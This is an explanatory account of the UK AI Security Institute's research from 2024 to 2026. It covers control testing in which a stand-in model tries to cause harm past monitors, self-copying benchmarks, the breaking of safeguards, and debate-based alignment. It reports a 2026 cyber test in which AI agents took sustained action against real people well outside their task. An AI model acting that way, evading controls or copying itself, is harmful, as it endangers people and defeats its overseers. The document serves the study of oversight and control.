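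The institute's societal impacts team had been looking at criminal misuse since at least October 2024. Kyle added a dedicated team and a formal link with the Home Office. In July 2025, nearly five months after the announcement, UK AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertised for someone to lead this work. The advertisement suggests that the team took a while to build, though it may already have had staff or may have lost a leader. The institute filed the post under societal resilience, so the work ministers had presented as the core of the new security focus was still grouped with its research on society. The institute did not publish its approach to AI-made child abuse images until December.

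### Loss of control and the turn to solutions

Meyer also thought that the institute no longer seemed to focus on "AI running amok". This was understandable, because the government's press release did not mention loss of control. But Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and on 24 February he told Parliament that the country could not afford to ignore risks from the models themselves.

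On 5 March the government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, the first grant fund created under the institute's new name. Academics and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* listed the fund's four subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Control means measures that keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to get round them, so two of the four subjects, control and alignment, were about loss of control.

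Ministers presented the fund mainly as a way to protect national security and critical infrastructure, and to build the public trust that would speed up the adoption of AI. In the same announcement, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, Hogarth still used the old word when he called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in "technical AI safety". The announcement did not divide the £5 million among the four subjects, so it doesn't show how much would go to research on loss of control. The fund was also small, enough for 25 projects if each received the maximum.

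Six days later, on 11 March, the institute explained the thinking behind this work in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It argued that AI systems were gaining capabilities faster than anyone was learning to make them safe, and that the gap was "growing fast", but it didn't measure the gap. The institute's tests in 2024 had shown that safeguards were weak, which supports the claim that a gap existed but doesn't show how quickly it was widening.

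The institute said it had spent the past year building tests and would now do and fund more research on reducing the risks. It was hiring for a safeguards team to work on misuse, and for separate control and alignment teams to work on loss of control.

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, restrict who gets access and fix weaknesses quickly. Once the company publishes the model's weights, it largely loses every option except the training, and users can train the refusals away. This complicated Kyle's instruction to test open models, because a test done after release might reveal a danger that nobody could remove.

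Safeguards against misuse are also designed to stop people, not a model that is deliberately trying to defeat them, so the institute wanted research on control. Testers would have a stand-in model try to cause harm in a simulated workplace and see whether the protective measures caught it. The institute did not expect control to work indefinitely, because past a certain level of capability, human auditors would no longer be able to keep up with what the systems were doing. It therefore also wanted to fund alignment research.

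These were plans, backed by job advertisements and a modest fund, but published research soon followed. On 11 April the institute released a paper on how to evaluate control measures for AI agents, and by the end of the first week of May it had published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help.

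## The May 2025 research agenda and what followed

In May 2025, three months after its change of name, the AI Security Institute published a full account of its research, *Our Research Agenda*. The programme has two halves. Risk research measures what AI systems can do and how that could lead to harm, while solutions research looks for ways to prevent the harm. Solutions research was the bigger change, because the February 2024 list had covered only tests. The institute called the agenda a snapshot and said that some of its methods and aims were too sensitive to publish.

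### How the institute chose its topics

The institute prioritised risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens. It also prioritised solutions that a government research body is best placed to deliver. This last criterion is easy to apply to biological weapons, where the state holds secrets that companies don't, but harder to apply to alignment, because AI companies have their own alignment researchers.

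The institute expected its work to have an effect in three ways, all of which depend on other people choosing to act. It would keep officials informed, mainly in Britain and the United States, turn its findings into standards and good practice for companies and governments to adopt, and test companies' models and tell the developers about weaknesses.

### Six kinds of risk

The cyber misuse researchers asked which abilities would let an AI system support serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, and how skilled a user would need to be to draw them out. They had built more than 80 automated tests, the hardest of which required roughly expert skill. Automated tests are quick enough to run before a model's release, but the institute had found that they often fail to show the full extent of a model's abilities. So it also had cyber and AI specialists work with models directly,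 and it measured how much human help an AI agent needed to finish a task. It planned to compare less skilled people using AI with others using only the internet, a comparison its 2023 cyber study had lacked.

The institute gave a one-sentence definition of dual-use science, which covers AI systems that are good at scientific work and the ways people could misuse them, and withheld further detail. It published biology results seven months later, so it was apparently protecting its methods and plans more than its findings.

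The criminal misuse domain, which grew out of the team Kyle had announced in Munich, covered how much more AI helps with crime than the internet already does. Researchers worked with government partners to write requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. They reworded these requests to make a larger set and gave them to a range of models. Another model then graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one.

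The institute acknowledged that this test used only text, allowed one exchange per request and measured only whether a model complied. The last limit matters most, because a model can comply without giving the user any uplift. The institute planned studies with human participants to measure uplift.

The autonomous systems team studied loss of control, asking whether AI systems are able to escape human control and, separately, whether they are inclined to. For the first question, it borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. The team broke dangerous abilities down into smaller ones and tested each in a simulated setting. Its benchmark for whether a system can copy itself across the internet had 50 tasks. Testing the smaller abilities can reveal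 progress before any model can do the whole task, although a model that passes every part may still fail to combine them. Inclination is harder to measure, because a disastrous behaviour could be too rare to appear in a limited number of test runs.

The institute marked societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, although it had already been funding outside work on the subject. At this stage it mostly planned to collect evidence. Its own researchers would now track how people and organisations use AI, through usage data, interviews and fieldwork. They would look for signs of over-reliance on AI, instability in markets where many AI agents interact, failures of AI built into critical infrastructure, and disruption to the labour market. Birtwistle had said in February that ministers had no clear plan on several subjects, including jobs.

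In the human influence domain, researchers ran laboratory studies on whether AI can persuade, deceive or manipulate people, including through the emotional bonds that some users form with chatbots. In one study, people and AI systems played a game in which a "detective" tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with them, and that player is told either to be honest or to lie. An AI system can take either role, so researchers can compare its skill at lying and at spotting lies with a person's. Lying about gender in a short game has no real consequences, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that someone has confided in for months. The team also surveyed more than a thousand people, and most British respondents thought that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it isn't human.

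The table compares the agenda with the institute's two earlier lists.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Under dual-use capabilities | Under misuse | Separate domain |
| Chemistry and biology | Under dual-use capabilities | Under misuse | Separate domain, details withheld |
| Other crime | Acquiring weapons | Not listed | Separate domain |
| Self-copying and loss of control | Separate category | Under autonomous systems | Separate domain |
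| AI that builds stronger AI | Under loss of control | Under autonomous systems | Not listed as a risk |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Under dual-use capabilities and societal impacts | Under autonomous systems | Separate domain |
| Disinformation | Under dual-use capabilities | Not listed | Spread of AI-made content, under societal resilience |
| Bias | Under societal impacts | Not listed | Not listed |
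| Theft of model weights | Under system security | Not listed | Under autonomous systems and control |
| Safeguards | Tests for weaknesses | Tests for weaknesses | Tests and improvements |
| Control and alignment | General safety research, no separate areas | Alignment research starting, outside the test list | Two separate areas of solutions research |

The founding paper had treated the theft of model weights as a matter of insecure systems. The institute now also wanted to know whether an AI system could steal the weights itself.

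### Better measurement

Two general programmes served all six domains. In one, the science of evaluations, researchers checked the quality of the institute's own tests and other people's. One of their projects was a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, a statistical method that pools results from related tasks and AI models so that researchers can learn more from a few runs on a new model. They also wanted to predict a new model's abilities before testing it.

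The second programme, called capabilities post-training, tried to draw out everything a model can do by improving the instructions, tools and software around it. The AI Security Institute later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that, after two weeks of concentrated work on the set-up around one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The better set-up also needed only about 13% of the processing budget to reach a 25% success rate.

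### Safeguards and control

Safeguards researchers attacked models' protections to find weaknesses, then worked with developers to fix them. They had tested early versions of a filter that Anthropic built to block harmful exchanges. They had also published AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, and found that leading models complied surprisingly often, even without any attempt to bypass their training.

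Some safeguards later improved a great deal. In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's. But biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Safeguards seemed to improve when companies put work into them.

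The control team focused on AI systems that companies use internally, where the systems may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure.

### Alignment, step by step

The alignment team started from the premise that nobody has a reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable AI system from getting round its safeguards. The AI Security Institute explained the team's plan on the forum LessWrong the day after it published the agenda.

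The plan starts with a *safety-case sketch*. Researchers take a proposed alignment method, imagine that a developer has used it, and write down everything the developer would have to show before anyone should trust the result. Wherever the evidence is missing, they have found a research problem. The team's first sketch was for debate, the method Irving was known for, which it hoped to set up so that the winning strategy is to answer honestly and accurately. The developer would have to defend four claims:

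1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The system will behave much the same way in use as it did in training.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The second claim faces the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. In some debates, a dishonest player can build an argument in polynomial time that an honest player would need exponential time to refute, so the dishonest player wins once the problem is large enough. The team was working on a new form of debate to fix this. The third claim is doubtful because questions in real use may differ from those in training. Continuing to train the system while people use it could help on average, but any single answer could still be dishonest.

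The team aimed at honesty first because a system far more capable than people could otherwise hide what its overseers need to know. Honesty would also be useful early on, because people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, or let it help with the rest of alignment research without fear of sabotage. The team also thought honesty was easier to define precisely than other parts of alignment, and that it could be checked in some cases. But the team did not yet have a formal definition, and debate as it stood aimed at correct answers, which is a stricter target than honesty. The team accepted that honesty would not be enough, because an honest system can be wrong.

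To support the first two claims, the team wanted what it called an *asymptotic guarantee*. This is a mathematical proof that a system will have a stated property if a process such as training has enough resources (good human data, time, a large enough network) and has converged. Here the property might be that the system answers correctly at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small error rate. The team saw this as a middle way between experiments on today's models, whose results may not hold for much stronger ones, and a complete formal proof about a real system, which is probably out of reach.

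The proof's weak point is its condition that training has converged, which roughly means that more training would no longer change how the system plays. The proof applies only to an end state in which neither side of the debate could do better by changing strategy. Training can miss that state if a system never tries the best strategy and so never learns that it works better. Standard theory guarantees that training will get close to the best result only for *convex* problems, which are like a valley with a single lowest point, where going downhill always leads to the bottom. Training a neural network is more like going downhill in a mountain range, with many valleys to get stuck in. The team hoped for theory closer to real networks, and wanted experiments to test whether debate training reaches the end state the proof requires.

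The difficulty with the fourth claim is that some errors remain even if the guarantee holds. If ε is one in a thousand and the system answers a million questions, it will get up to a thousand wrong. Most of those errors might be harmless if they were random, as standard theory assumes, but in the worst case a capable system could choose where to make them.

The team said that all this was still a long way from a finished safety case. One commenter on the post did not expect debate to work at all, but thought the smaller problems the team had identified would be useful anyway. That is probably the best defence of the approach. It is also the best argument for a government role, since the team believed that researchers left to themselves tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test. The institute could work out what was missing and pay specialists from other fields to study it.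 It estimated that there were already enough problems to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

### From the agenda to late 2026

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for this kind of research, roughly three times the size of the Challenge Fund. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that the institute should avoid becoming a research funder because doing so could overstretch its technical staff.

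The *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed in December 2025, with combined results from more than 30 systems. According to the AI Security Institute, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50%. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete any cyber task that would normally require more than ten years' experience. Models still struggled with realistic multi-step attacks. On 11 of the institute's tests of self-copying, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. These tests were simplified, and models did worst at the later stages of the process. The institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

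The AI Security Institute also studied human influence. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, in which 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily.

The institute still had the May 2025 agenda on its website in June 2026, and its newer priorities appear in separate posts. Some of these priorities came from problems with its own tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It was ready to resume most testing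 around 1 October.

By September 2026, the institute's access to new models was in doubt. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until an American review. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

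The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which could be long enough for the institute to miss a model entirely, given the pace of its testing in 2024. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach.

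The institute was also becoming more concerned with what happens before a model is ready for release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it wrote that risks were now emerging during development and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. It offered to help companies develop better practices, but said it was not trying to impose requirements.

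The directors went further in their letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

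The institute listed AI that builds stronger AI as a risk in 2023 and 2024. The May 2025 agenda did not include it among the risks, although the institute had kept testing simplified versions of it. The institute later published an explainer on the subject, *Technical primer*, on the same day as the letter. In it, the institute warned that faster development could leave too little time to measure new abilities and test protections against them.

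Two days later, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) called the ability to monitor AI systems "a priority research area" and reported that the institute's pre-release tests showed this ability weakening. In the May 2025 agenda, monitoring was one of many topics under autonomous systems, safeguards and control. The institute filed the new work under "Model Transparency", a heading that matches none of the agenda's programmes, which suggests that it had reorganised at least some of its research since then.
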